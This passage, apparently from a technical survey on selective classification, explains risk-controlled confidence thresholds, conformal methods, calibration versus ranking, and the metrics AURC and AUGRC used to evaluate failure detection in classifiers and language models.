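Even this correction may be too small. The proof sketch assumes that each threshold is fixed in advance, but the search picks later thresholds based on errors it has already counted in the same data. A stricter correction covers every threshold the search could have reached. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) makes such a correction by dividing δ by the number of labelled examples, since each example's score is a candidate threshold. In the example with 1,000 photographs, this raises the bound to 23%.

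The halving search can also miss the largest coverage that passes. Suppose we run it on the ten photographs with a ceiling of 25%, using the measured risk in place of the bound. It first tries a threshold of 0.85, which passes with a risk of 20%, then 0.70, which fails at 29%, and ends at 0.80, which accepts six photographs. Accepting nine would also have passed. The search reliably finds the largest coverage only if the bound rises steadily with coverage. The algorithm also returns a threshold even when every threshold it tried has failed, so the user has to check that the reported bound is below the ceiling.

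Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm with δ = 0.001 and the maximum softmax response as the score. They set the thresholds on one half of each dataset's validation images and measured the results on the other half. In the ImageNet row, a prediction counts as correct if the true label is among the classifier's five most probable classes.

| Data | Risk ceiling | Coverage | Measured selective risk |
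|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 59.5% | 9.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.9% |

The measured risk stayed below the bound in every reported test. The share of images the classifier could answer under a low risk ceiling depended heavily on the difficulty of the task. With a ceiling of 1% on CIFAR-10, it answered for more than three quarters of the images, while with a ceiling of 2% on CIFAR-100, it answered for about a fifth.

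*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the algorithm to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. The software withholds an identification if its confidence is too low.

### When the data change

The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and the future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. Jaeger and colleagues tested the guarantee when this assumption fails. Using ConfidNet as the confidence score on CIFAR-100, they set thresholds on clean validation images for a selective risk ceiling of 15% and several values of δ, and then measured the selective risk on new images.

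The guarantee held on clean test images, where any excess over the 15% risk ceiling was negligible. It began to fail on corrupted images as the corruption increased, first for larger values of δ, because a smaller δ leaves a wider safety margin. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that such tests could help practitioners estimate roughly how far the risk may exceed the ceiling and how much shift a smaller δ could offset.

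The margin protects poorly against shift, though, because it is meant to cover chance variation in the sample and shrinks as the sample grows. With 100 errors in 600 accepted examples and δ′ = 0.05, the bound is 2.7 percentage points above the measured risk. With 10,000 errors in 60,000, it is a quarter of a point above. Collecting more clean images therefore gives a more precise threshold for clean images but less protection against corrupted ones.

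A guarantee on selective risk can fail even if the score ranks every input perfectly, because the right threshold depends on the mix of inputs. In the example with 200 inputs, accepting all the safer inputs and half of the riskier ones gave a selective risk of 20%. Suppose the share of safer inputs falls from 50% to 20%, while each input keeps the same conditional risk. The same rule now accepts 60% of inputs, and its selective risk rises to (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4)/0.6 = 30%.

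### Thresholds for language models

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply the same idea to question answering. A language model answers held-out questions, and each answer gets an uncertainty score and is labeled right or wrong. For every candidate threshold, the method computes an upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers. It then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound does not exceed the ceiling. If none qualifies, it reports that the ceiling is unattainable.

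They compare the exact bound used by Geifman and El-Yaniv with a simpler one based on Hoeffding's inequality:

b = e/n + √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n)

The simpler bound is valid but needs more data than necessary at low error rates, because its margin is the same whether the measured rate is 1% or 50%. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% with δ′ = 0.05 takes 600 accepted answers with no errors under the simpler bound, but only 59 under the exact bound.

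Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models with up to 14 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA, which asks for free-text answers. Their uncertainty score was semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of ten sampled answers to a question differ. They split each dataset in half at random 100 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The table gives TriviaQA results for three of the models, using the exact bound.

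| Model | Error rate on all questions | Ceiling | Accepted | Error rate among accepted | Splits with no valid threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 10% | 93.7% | 9.0% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 5% | 71.6% | 4.2% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 10% | 51.7% | 8.6% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 5% | 23.8% | 3.8% | 34 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 10% | 56.7% | 8.6% | 0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 5% | 29.9% | 5.7% | 99 |

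With the simpler bound, six of the seven models had no valid threshold for the 5% ceiling in any of the 100 splits.

In the last row, the only split that produced a threshold had an error rate above the ceiling. Similarly, on CommonsenseQA, the procedure found a threshold for Vicuna-13B at the 5% ceiling in 14 splits, and the average error rate in those splits was 5.5%. These results do not by themselves contradict the guarantee, which limits how often the procedure returns a bad threshold across all attempts. When most attempts return nothing, a large share of the few thresholds returned can be bad. A user who gets a threshold only after several failed attempts therefore has reason to doubt it.

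The theorem requires K candidate thresholds fixed before anyone sees the labelled results, and it divides δ by K. In their experiments, Dong and Shinnou tried every observed score and did not divide δ. They justify this with fixed-sequence testing, which checks thresholds in a set order and does not require dividing δ. But that method must stop at the first threshold that fails, while their published algorithm continues to the end and keeps the last one that passes. The error rates in the table are therefore useful evidence, but the theorem does not cover the procedure that produced them.

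### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction methods give guarantees without assumptions about the model or the shape of the data distribution. Most require only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the labelled examples and the new inputs together would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent data.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) uses this approach to decide which predictions to trust, for any loss L between 0 and 1. The method uses labelled examples to compute an e-value for each new input, which is a non-negative number E such that the expected value of L × E is at most 1. To keep the risk at most α, the system can accept the prediction if E is at least 1/α. For every accepted prediction, αE is at least 1, so the loss is at most α × L × E, which has an expected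 value of at most α.

This procedure controls the loss from accepted predictions averaged over all inputs, including the filtered ones. For the ten photographs at τ = 0.75, that average is 1/10, because there is one silent failure. A second procedure controls the average loss per accepted prediction in a batch, which is 1/6 in the example because six predictions are accepted. The first measure suits a user who needs to limit the total damage, but it allows a system that accepts very few predictions to be quite unreliable on those. A user who wants each accepted prediction to be trustworthy is better served by the second.

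The guarantees of Bai and Jin hold on average over repeated draws of the data, so an average risk of 10% can include some draws that lead to 15% and others that lead to 5%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds with high probability for the particular threshold the user ends up with. Bai and Jin's method, however, needs no correction for testing many thresholds and can handle losses that vary in size, such as the money spent on a drug candidate that turns out to be inactive. On a real drug-discovery dataset, the average cost among the selected compounds stayed within the limit. They also extend the method to covariate shift. The usual way to handle such a shift is to give more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new inputs, which requires a good estimate of how the inputs have changed.

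Many conformal methods assume that the risk moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. Selective risk can violate this assumption, as with the ten photographs. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relies on stability, which is how little the chosen threshold depends on any single example. The method takes the lowest threshold that keeps the measured risk within the ceiling, and its guarantee is better when that choice is more stable. On a small sample, the choice can be very unstable. With a ceiling of 23%, the lowest valid threshold for the ten photographs is 0.50, which accepts nine. If we remove the photograph with a score of 0.60, the lowest valid threshold rises to 0.80.

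### Separate limits for each class

A system can meet a single ceiling on selective risk while nearly always failing on one class. Suppose it accepts 90 photographs of cats and labels them all correctly, but also accepts two photographs of foxes and labels both "cat". Its selective risk is 2/92, or about 2%.

Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, set a separate ceiling on the error rate for each of two classes. A class's error rate is the share of mistakes among the inputs that belong to it and receive a decision. The method uses two thresholds on a score that is high for the first class and low for the second. It assigns the first class above the upper threshold and the second class below the lower one, and it withholds a decision in between. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, both error rates are within their ceilings at once. This guarantee still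 holds if the proportions of the classes change, provided that the inputs within each class keep the same distribution.

The method was tested on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, with a 25% ceiling on the error rate for each class and 1,000 random splits of the data. A standard method that must classify everyone kept one error rate near its target, but the other was far above 25%. When the system could withhold decisions, both rates were typically below 25%.

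### Calibration and ranking

None of these methods requires the confidence score to be a probability. They use the score to rank predictions and then count mistakes on labelled data. Jaeger and colleagues stress that ranking is independent of calibration, the match between scores and observed frequencies of success.

If all ten photographs get a score of 0.7, the score is perfectly calibrated, because seven of the ten predictions are correct. But it is useless for filtering, like the constant score of 0.75 in the previous section. Now suppose that the seven correct predictions get a score of 0.02 and the three wrong ones get 0.01. These scores are badly calibrated as probabilities, but a threshold of 0.015 accepts every correct prediction and rejects every wrong one.

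Poor calibration is easier to repair than a failure to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. A designer with labelled data can map 0.02 to 1 and 0.01 to 0, which fixes the calibration and preserves the order. No function of the constant score can separate the predictions, because they all have the same score. Jaeger and colleagues repaired calibration with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities. With it, even scores that measure distance from the training data became competitive in calibration with the softmax output.

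Calibration matters when someone uses the score's numerical value. A doctor who sees "90%" next to a diagnosis will probably take it to mean that nine out of ten such diagnoses are right, and may therefore skip a second test. A classifier's average confidence can also be used to estimate its accuracy on a new, unlabelled dataset, but only if the scores are calibrated on that dataset.

Calibration also matters when a designer calculates τ from a cost and has no labelled data to check it. With a filtering cost of 0.3, Chow's rule gives τ = 0.7 if the score is the probability of being correct. If the true probability is the square of the score, as in the earlier example of an overconfident classifier, the threshold should be √0.7, or about 0.84. At a score of 0.7, the prediction is right only 49% of the time, so accepting it has an expected cost of 0.51, compared with 0.3 for filtering it. With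 labelled data, the designer could add up the costs at each threshold, as in the table of ten photographs, and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost without knowing that the scores were inflated.

Even in this case, a calibrated score also needs to rank inputs well. If all 200 inputs in the earlier example have a calibrated score of 0.75, Chow's rule accepts them all, at an expected cost of 200 × 0.25 = 50. A score that separated the safer inputs from the riskier ones would let the system reject the riskier half, reducing the expected cost to 10 + 30 = 40.

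A low calibration error does not guarantee a low selective risk. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping predictions with similar scores and averaging the gap between each group's mean score and its accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues question what guarantee a practitioner could derive from a calibration error of 0.11 on familiar data, and propose selection with guaranteed risk as more useful. Calibration can also fail under distribution shift, since scores that are calibrated on clean images are often overconfident on corrupted ones.

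### Calibration methods can harm failure detection

Zhu and colleagues found that better-calibrated classifiers are often worse at detecting their own mistakes. They trained networks with four methods known to improve calibration. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the true class with a slightly lower one. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies with confidence, and the Lₚ-norm method penalises large logits. The methods did reduce calibration error. On CIFAR-100, for instance, focal loss lowered it from 15.0% to 5.7% for a ResNet110 network.

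The table shows, for the same network, how often a randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.1% | 84.9% |
| Mixup | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| Label smoothing | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| Focal loss | 90.7% | 84.6% |
| Lₚ norm | 88.2% | 82.1% |

The ranking improved only with focal loss on CIFAR-10, and even there focal loss made it worse with the two other networks that Zhu and colleagues tested. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, ranging from 93.8% to 94.7%, so the worse rankings come mostly from the scores.

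They also tested temperature scaling, which rescales all logits by a single constant. When they chose the constant on validation data, scaling made the ranking slightly worse in all six combinations of network and dataset. Even when they chose the constant on the test data, the gain was at most about 0.2 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to how the training methods reduce overconfidence. The methods lower the scores of all predictions, including the correct ones, until the average confidence matches the accuracy. This erases information about which examples are hard and leaves correct and wrong predictions with similar scores.

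Proper scoring rules are measures, such as squared error, that reward a forecaster for reporting true probabilities. Their expected value is the sum of a calibration loss, a grouping loss, and an irreducible loss from the randomness of the labels. The grouping loss measures how much the true probabilities differ among inputs with the same score. For the 200 inputs with a constant score of 0.75, the calibration loss under squared error is 0. The true probabilities of success are 0.9 and 0.6, each 0.15 away from the score, so the grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225. The irreducible loss is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.6 × 0.4, which is 0.165. Calibration methods reduce the calibration loss but can increase the grouping loss, which a threshold on the score cannot undo.

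Good calibration does not have to come at the expense of ranking. Zhu and colleagues report that their own training method improved both.

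## How is a score measured against the failure label?

Once a test set has failure labels, a threshold sorts its predictions into four groups. For the ten photographs at τ = 0.75, the counts are:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5 (true positives) | 1 (false positive) | 6 |
| Filtered | 2 (false negatives) | 2 (true negatives) | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The names in brackets come from Jaeger and colleagues. They are easy to misread because a "true positive" is an accepted correct prediction, not a detected failure.

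### Measures at one threshold

At this threshold the coverage is 6/10, and the selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, is 1/6. Traub and colleagues add the generalized risk, which divides the silent failures by the number of all inputs, including the filtered ones:

Generalized risk(τ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(m(xᵢ), yᵢ) 𝕀(g(xᵢ) ≥ τ)

Under 0/1 loss this is 1/10, or 10%. It always equals the coverage times the selective risk, in this case 0.6 × 1/6.

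The selective risk estimates the probability that an accepted prediction is wrong, while the generalized risk estimates the probability that a prediction is both accepted and wrong. A patient whose scan the system has already accepted needs the selective risk. A hospital needs the generalized risk to estimate how many of its next 1,000 scans will end in an unnoticed error. If that risk is 10%, the hospital can expect about 100 such errors.

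Lowering the threshold can raise or lower the selective risk, but it never lowers the generalized risk, because it cannot reduce the number of silent failures.

### Ranking across all thresholds

A score that looks better than another at τ = 0.75 may look worse at a different threshold. Researchers who develop scores usually don't know which threshold a user will choose, so they prefer measures that combine all thresholds.

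One such measure is AUROC_f, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where the "f" stands for failure. For every threshold, the curve plots the share of correct predictions that the system accepts against the share of wrong predictions it accepts. For the ten photographs, these shares are 5/7 and 1/3 at τ = 0.75. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Earlier sections reported this probability for several scores. For the photographs, it is 14/21, or 0.667.

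A pair with equal scores counts as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) used AUROC_f to compare nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images. It also reported the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 80%. If correct predictions are the positive class, this is the share of wrong predictions that are accepted when the threshold is just low enough to accept at least 80% of the correct ones. For the ten photographs, that threshold is 0.60. It accepts six of the seven correct predictions and two of the three wrong ones, so the false positive rate is 67%.

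### Areas under risk–coverage curves

AURC is the area under the curve that plots selective risk against coverage. It is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower values are better. Jaeger and colleagues compute it with the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points of the curve with straight lines. For the ten photographs this gives 0.186. Some other implementations average the selective risk over the ten possible coverages, which gives 0.201. The difference shrinks as the test set grows.

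The curve needs a rule for coverages below the smallest one the score can reach. Jaeger and colleagues extend the last selective risk horizontally to zero coverage. They found an older implementation in which the risk dropped to zero below that smallest coverage, which favours scores with many ties at the top. In the coarse grades from the section on thresholds, for example, the highest grade contains four photographs, one of them a failure, so the curve starts at a coverage of 0.4 with a selective risk of 0.25. With the horizontal extension, AURC is 0.255. If the area below 0.4 counts as zero, AURC falls to 0.155, and the coarse grades look better than the original scores they were made from.

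AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the ordering, because even a perfect ordering has to accept wrong predictions at high coverage. For a classifier with accuracy a, the lowest possible AURC on a large test set is

AURC* = 1 − a + a ln a

With a = 0.7, the minimum AURC is 0.050. Excess AURC subtracts this minimum from the AURC, which leaves 0.136 for the ten photographs. Excess AURC is the same quantity as Rabanser and Papernot's average gap to a perfect ordering.

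Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed excess AURC in 2018 to isolate the quality of the ordering, but Traub and colleagues point out that it doesn't fully succeed. Random scores have an excess AURC of −a ln a, where a is the classifier's accuracy. This is 0.25 at 70% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%, although the ordering is equally uninformative and AUROC_f is 0.5 in both cases.

AUGRC is the area under the curve that plots generalized risk against coverage. For the ten photographs, the generalized risk is 0 when the system accepts one or two of them, 0.1 for three to six, 0.2 for seven to nine and 0.3 for all ten. The trapezoid rule gives an area of 0.115. Traub and colleagues show that AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC_f:

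AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

In the example, the AUGRC is 0.333 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.070 + 0.045 = 0.115. The first term is the penalty for ranking wrong predictions above correct ones, and the second is the AUGRC of a perfect ordering. Random scores give ½(1 − acc), which is 0.15 here.

If we draw two predictions at random and use the score of one as the threshold, AUGRC is the probability that the other is a silent failure. Traub and colleagues instead describe it as the probability that both predictions are failures, or that one is a failure that scores higher than the other, which is correct. That probability is actually twice the AUGRC. For the ten photographs, it is 0.09 + 0.14 = 0.23, while the AUGRC is 0.115.

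The next table gives the four measures for the ten photographs and for two altered versions of the example. In the column "two more mistakes", the classifier also fails on the photographs at 0.60 and 0.50. In the last column, the classifier makes the same three mistakes as in the original example, but the most confident of them moves from third place in the ranking to first.

| Measure | Better if | Original | Two more mistakes | Top failure moved to first |
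|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC_f | higher | 0.667 | 0.880 | 0.571 |
| Excess AURC | lower | 0.136 | 0.078 | 0.336 |
| AURC | lower | 0.186 | 0.231 | 0.386 |
| AUGRC | lower | 0.115 | 0.155 | 0.135 |

### Counting the classifier's own mistakes

When the classifier makes two more mistakes, AUROC_f and excess AURC both improve, even though the classifier is worse. The section on failure labels describes the same effect: a confidence score that changes the classifier's predictions also changes the failure labels it is evaluated against. AURC and AUGRC both get worse, as they should if the aim is to avoid silent failures.

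Measures based on precision and recall have similar problems. If correct predictions are the positive class, the area under the precision–recall curve reaches its maximum for any perfect ordering, however many mistakes the classifier makes. If failures are the positive class, as in the AUPR-Error of Corbière and colleagues, the area tends to grow with the number of failures. In the example, the two additional mistakes raise it from 0.63 to 0.93. Jaeger and colleagues observe that this measure is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier is wrong most often.

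For this reason they looked for a single number that works with any confidence score and reflects the score's effect on the classifier. They considered reporting accuracy alongside AUROC_f, but readers would then have to decide how to weight the two numbers when ranking the scores. AURC combines the two without manually chosen weights, and they recommended it as the primary measure for all research on failure detection.

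Their main example is the earlier comparison of ConfidNet with the Monte Carlo dropout baseline. ConfidNet has the better AUROC_f on CIFAR-100 but the lower accuracy, because the baseline averages 50 runs for each image and the average is right more often. The identity for AUGRC shows how the two effects add up:

| CIFAR-100 | ConfidNet | Dropout baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC_f | 88.9% | 87.5% |
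| Accuracy | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| AUGRC, penalty for ordering | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| AUGRC, minimum for this accuracy | 0.036 | 0.030 |
| AUGRC, total | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| AURC | 0.073 | 0.067 |

ConfidNet's better ordering lowers its AUGRC by about 0.001, but its additional mistakes raise it by about 0.006. At its current accuracy, ConfidNet would need an AUROC_f of about 91.1% to match the baseline's AUGRC. On CIFAR-10, the difference in accuracy is much smaller (94.3% against 94.5%), and so is the baseline's lead, with an AURC of 0.00523 against 0.00532. AURC and AUGRC rank the two systems in the same order on both datasets.

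Bernhardt and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same property of risk–coverage curves. An ensemble is typically more accurate than a single network, so its curve may be lower even if both detect their own failures equally well. A reader could then credit the confidence score with an improvement that came from the classifier. They chose AUROC_f to avoid this confusion.

Their objection is sound when the goal is to find the score that best orders a classifier's predictions. It matters less when choosing a complete system, because every silent failure harms the user, whether it comes from a poor classifier or a poor score. The disagreement disappears when all the scores come from the same trained classifier. Accuracy is then fixed and AUGRC falls linearly as AUROC_f rises, so both measures rank the scores in the same order. AURC may still rank them differently.

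### The weight of a confident failure

In 2024, Traub and colleagues proposed replacing AURC with AUGRC. Three of them, including Jaeger, had also written the paper that recommended AURC. The group's main objection to AURC is that it gives too much weight to the failures with the highest scores.

In the last column of the table of measures, moving one failure from third place to first raises AURC from 0.186 to 0.386, but AUGRC only from 0.115 to 0.135. This change is much worse than two more mistakes by AURC, but less bad by AUGRC.

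Selective risk divides the number of accepted failures by the number of accepted predictions. It is 100% when the system accepts one photograph and misclassifies it, and 50% when the system accepts two and misclassifies one. The failure with the highest confidence score therefore dominates the left end of the curve, where the system accepts few predictions. Generalized risk divides by the total number of predictions, N, so each accepted failure adds 1/N regardless of how many other predictions the system accepts.

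Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the weight exactly. For a large population, AURC is the average loss after multiplying each prediction's loss by

α = −ln(1 − G)

where G is the share of predictions whose score is no higher than this one's. The weights average 1, so AURC redistributes the overall risk towards confident predictions. For AUGRC the corresponding weight is G itself, since that is the share of coverages at which the system accepts the prediction.

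| Position of the failure | G | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.999 |

A failure's weight in AURC has no upper limit in a large population. On a test set of 9,000 images, the size Jaeger and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a failure ranked first has a weight of about 9.7 and adds 0.0011 to AURC. The maximum softmax response had a total AURC of 0.0056 on that test, so one such image would account for about a fifth of the AURC, but about 2% of the AUGRC.

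This matters because the most confident failures are often not real failures. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the reservation score of DeepGamblers, a method that learns a confidence score while training the classifier, with the entropy of the mean softmax output over dropout runs. DeepGamblers had the higher accuracy and AUROC_f, but the entropy score had the better AURC. DeepGamblers' classifier made 446 mistakes, and the four most confident ones produced the first four peaks in its selective risk curve. When Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident failures of both systems, they found images that were highly ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may amplify the effect of annotation errors.

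### Is the heavier weight a flaw?

Traub and colleagues list five requirements for a measure that combines thresholds:

- It should depend on both the accuracy and the ordering.
- It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
- Its assessment of the ordering should reflect how many swaps separate the ranking from a perfect one, as AUROC_f does.
- It should work with any confidence score, including scores that are not probabilities.
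- It should work with any error function, not only 0/1 loss.

The last two requirements exclude some familiar measures, because squared error and the log loss need probabilities and AUROC_f needs a binary failure label. An F1-based measure that Malinin and colleagues proposed in 2021 fails the requirement that a better classifier should get a better value. Traub and colleagues show that it gives a perfect classifier a worse value than one with 56% accuracy and a perfect ordering.

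AURC fails the second requirement in a less obvious way. If the three failures among the ten photographs were in places 1, 9 and 10, AUROC_f would still be 14/21 and accuracy would still be 0.7, but AURC would rise from 0.186 to 0.359. A classifier with four failures, in places 3, 5, 7 and 9, has a lower accuracy (0.6) and a lower AUROC_f (0.583), yet its AURC is better, at 0.276. AUGRC ranks the two classifiers in the same order as accuracy and AUROC_f, with 0.115 for the one with three failures and 0.180 for the one with four. Traub and colleagues constructed a similar reversal with 20 predictions.

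However, the argument assumes that AUROC_f is the right measure of an ordering. Any measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking than the bottom will assign different values to some orderings that have the same AUROC_f. AURC responds sensibly to individual changes, since it always improves when a wrong prediction becomes correct or when a failure trades places with a correct prediction below it. AURC and AUGRC differ only in how much each change affects them.

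The heavier weight may also suit users who let a system decide only the clearest cases and send the rest to a person. If the top failure ranks first and the system accepts two of the ten photographs, half of the accepted predictions are wrong. The generalized risk is only 10%, because the system accepts so few photographs, and low coverages therefore have little influence on AUGRC. By contrast, AURC gives the error rates at 20% and 90% coverage the same weight. Traub and colleagues would advise such a user to measure the selective risk at the intended coverage, which is better than either average if the user knows that coverage in advance.

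AUGRC also involves a choice of weights, which can easily be checked from its formula. For the ten photographs, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy lowers AUGRC about as much as a gain of two points in AUROC_f. This weighting comes from averaging the rate of silent failures evenly over all coverages, so a hospital that will always operate near 90% coverage has no particular reason to accept it.

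### How much the choice changes results

To see whether the choice matters in practice, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by both measures on Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark. They drew 500 random resamples of each test set and averaged each score's rank over them. The three best scores differed between the measures on five of the six datasets. Statistical tests showed that the rankings were stable under each measure, so Traub and colleagues attribute the differences to the measures rather than to chance in the test data.

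The size of the effect depends on whether the test sets are resampled. In the paper's ranks on the original test sets, the top three change between AURC and AUGRC on only three of the six: BREEDS, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For example, DeepGamblers' reservation score moves from eighth place under AURC to third under AUGRC on CIFAR-10.

A change in rank may also reflect a tiny difference in performance. On BREEDS, the maximum softmax response averaged over dropout runs falls from third place to seventh. Its AUGRC is 0.00689, compared with 0.00686 for the score in fourth place. The difference corresponds to 3 silent failures per 100,000 inputs, averaged over all coverages. Traub and colleagues advise caution about choosing a score for an application by its rank alone.

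### Leaving out low coverages

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, also criticise AURC and excess AURC, but for including very low coverages, when few applications would discard more than half of their inputs. They propose measuring the excess area only between a coverage equal to the classifier's accuracy and full coverage, where even a perfect ordering makes errors.

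For the ten photographs, the range runs from 0.7 to 1 and the area is 0.027. Moving the top failure from third place to first does not change the area, because the system accepts that photograph at every coverage in the range. The partial area therefore removes the excessive weight of confident failures, but it is also the same whether a failure is in first place or seventh.

Ao and colleagues also propose a simpler measure, the Trust Index, which is the accuracy among accepted predictions at the lower end of the range. In the example, the system accepts seven photographs there and classifies five correctly, so the index is 0.71.

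On ImageNet, the restriction changed the comparison between networks considerably:

| Network | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Partial excess area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 83.3% | 0.025 | 0.0065 |
| Swin Transformer | 84.4% | 0.041 | 0.0065 |
| ConvNeXt | 83.5% | 0.042 | 0.0064 |

ViT has a much better excess AURC than the other two. The three are almost equal at the coverages that Ao and colleagues consider realistic, so most of ViT's advantage comes from lower coverages.

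The assumption that users rarely need low coverage does not always hold. With selective risk capped at 2%, Geifman and El-Yaniv's classifier for CIFAR-100 could answer for only about a fifth of the images. The partial area's range also depends on the classifier's accuracy, so values for classifiers with different accuracies are not directly comparable. A classifier with 90% accuracy is measured over coverages above 90%, and one with 70% accuracy over coverages above 70%. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications in which some coverages are irrelevant. Using the same coverage limits for every classifier would avoid the dependence on accuracy.

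### AURC and AUGRC as training objectives

AURC remained in use after the criticism. Zhou and colleagues call it the leading measure for selective classification. They mention the objection that selective risk covers only accepted predictions, but they keep AURC and study how well a finite test set estimates its population value. The usual estimates are biased on small samples but converge to the true value as the sample grows.

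They also use AURC as a loss function for fine-tuning classifiers. This is practical because each prediction's weight depends only on its rank. A program can sort the scores once, look up the weights and add up the weighted losses, without recomputing the selective risk at every threshold.

Franc and colleagues had earlier considered AURC too hard to optimise and replaced it with an approximation, the ordering penalty described in the section on what a score must do. This penalty equals the generalized risk averaged over the possible coverages above zero. The penalty of 0.13 for the ten photographs is therefore their AUGRC, computed as a simple average instead of with the trapezoid rule. Zhou and colleagues describe the penalty as a lower bound on AURC and consider it unnecessary because AURC itself can serve as the objective.

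For a fixed classifier, ordering inputs by their conditional risk minimises both AURC and AUGRC. The choice between them affects only which ordering errors are most important to avoid when the score is imperfect.

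## Which confidence scores separate failures from successes in tests?

The best possible score ranks inputs by their true probability of error, which nobody knows outside artificial examples. Practical scores estimate this ranking from the classifier's output, repeated runs, additional training or stored training examples.

### Scores from a single output

The cheapest scores use only the logits and probabilities that a classifier computes anyway. For the photograph with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, they have these values:

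| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax response | max pₖ | 0.67 |
| Negative entropy | Σ pₖ ln pₖ | −0.83 |
| Sum of squares | Σ pₖ² | 0.51 |
| Maximum logit | max zₖ | 2 |
| Logit margin | highest logit − second-highest | 1 |
| Energy score | ln Σ exp(zₖ) | 2.41 |

With three classes, entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal, at ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so negative entropy works as a confidence score. The DOCTOR method uses the sum of squared probabilities in its uncertainty score, (1 − Σpₖ²)/Σpₖ².

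With two classes, the first three scores and the logit margin rank inputs identically, because the margin determines both probabilities. Their rankings can differ when there are three or more classes.

The maximum logit and the energy score depend on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax removes. Adding 10 to all three logits raises the maximum logit from 2 to 12 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Supporters of the maximum logit argue that the overall level helps to detect new classes, since an unfamiliar image may produce low logits for every class. The logit margin, like the softmax, does not depend on the overall level.

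### Repeated runs, learned scores and distances

Monte Carlo dropout runs the network repeatedly and can score the results by the maximum of the average probabilities, the entropy of the average probabilities (predictive entropy) or the average of each run's entropy (expected entropy). Mutual information, which is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, measures disagreement between runs.

Suppose two runs give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), so the predictive entropy is 0.69. Each run has an entropy of 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37. If both runs give (0.5, 0.5), the predictive entropy is still 0.69, but the mutual information is 0. Many researchers associate mutual information with gaps in the model's knowledge and expected entropy with ambiguity in the data.

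Learned scores, such as ConfidNet, need additional training. DeepGamblers gives the classifier one more output, called the reservation, and trains it with a loss based on portfolio theory. A method by DeVries and Taylor adds a confidence output that controls how much of the true label is mixed into the prediction during training, with a penalty for mixing in more. The loss is lowest when this output is high where the network does well without the label and low elsewhere.

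Distance scores compare an input's internal features φ(x) with those of training examples. The Mahalanobis score is

g(x) = maxᵢ −(φ(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the average feature vector of class i and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how features vary within classes. The matrix makes a deviation count for less in directions where the features vary a lot. If the standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 3 in another, independent one, a step of length 3 adds 9 to the squared distance in the first direction but only 1 in the second.

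A simpler score is minus the distance to the k-th nearest training example. TrustScore takes the distance to the nearest example outside the predicted class and divides it by the distance to the nearest example inside it. Unlike the other two scores, TrustScore depends on the predicted class.

### The first broad benchmarks

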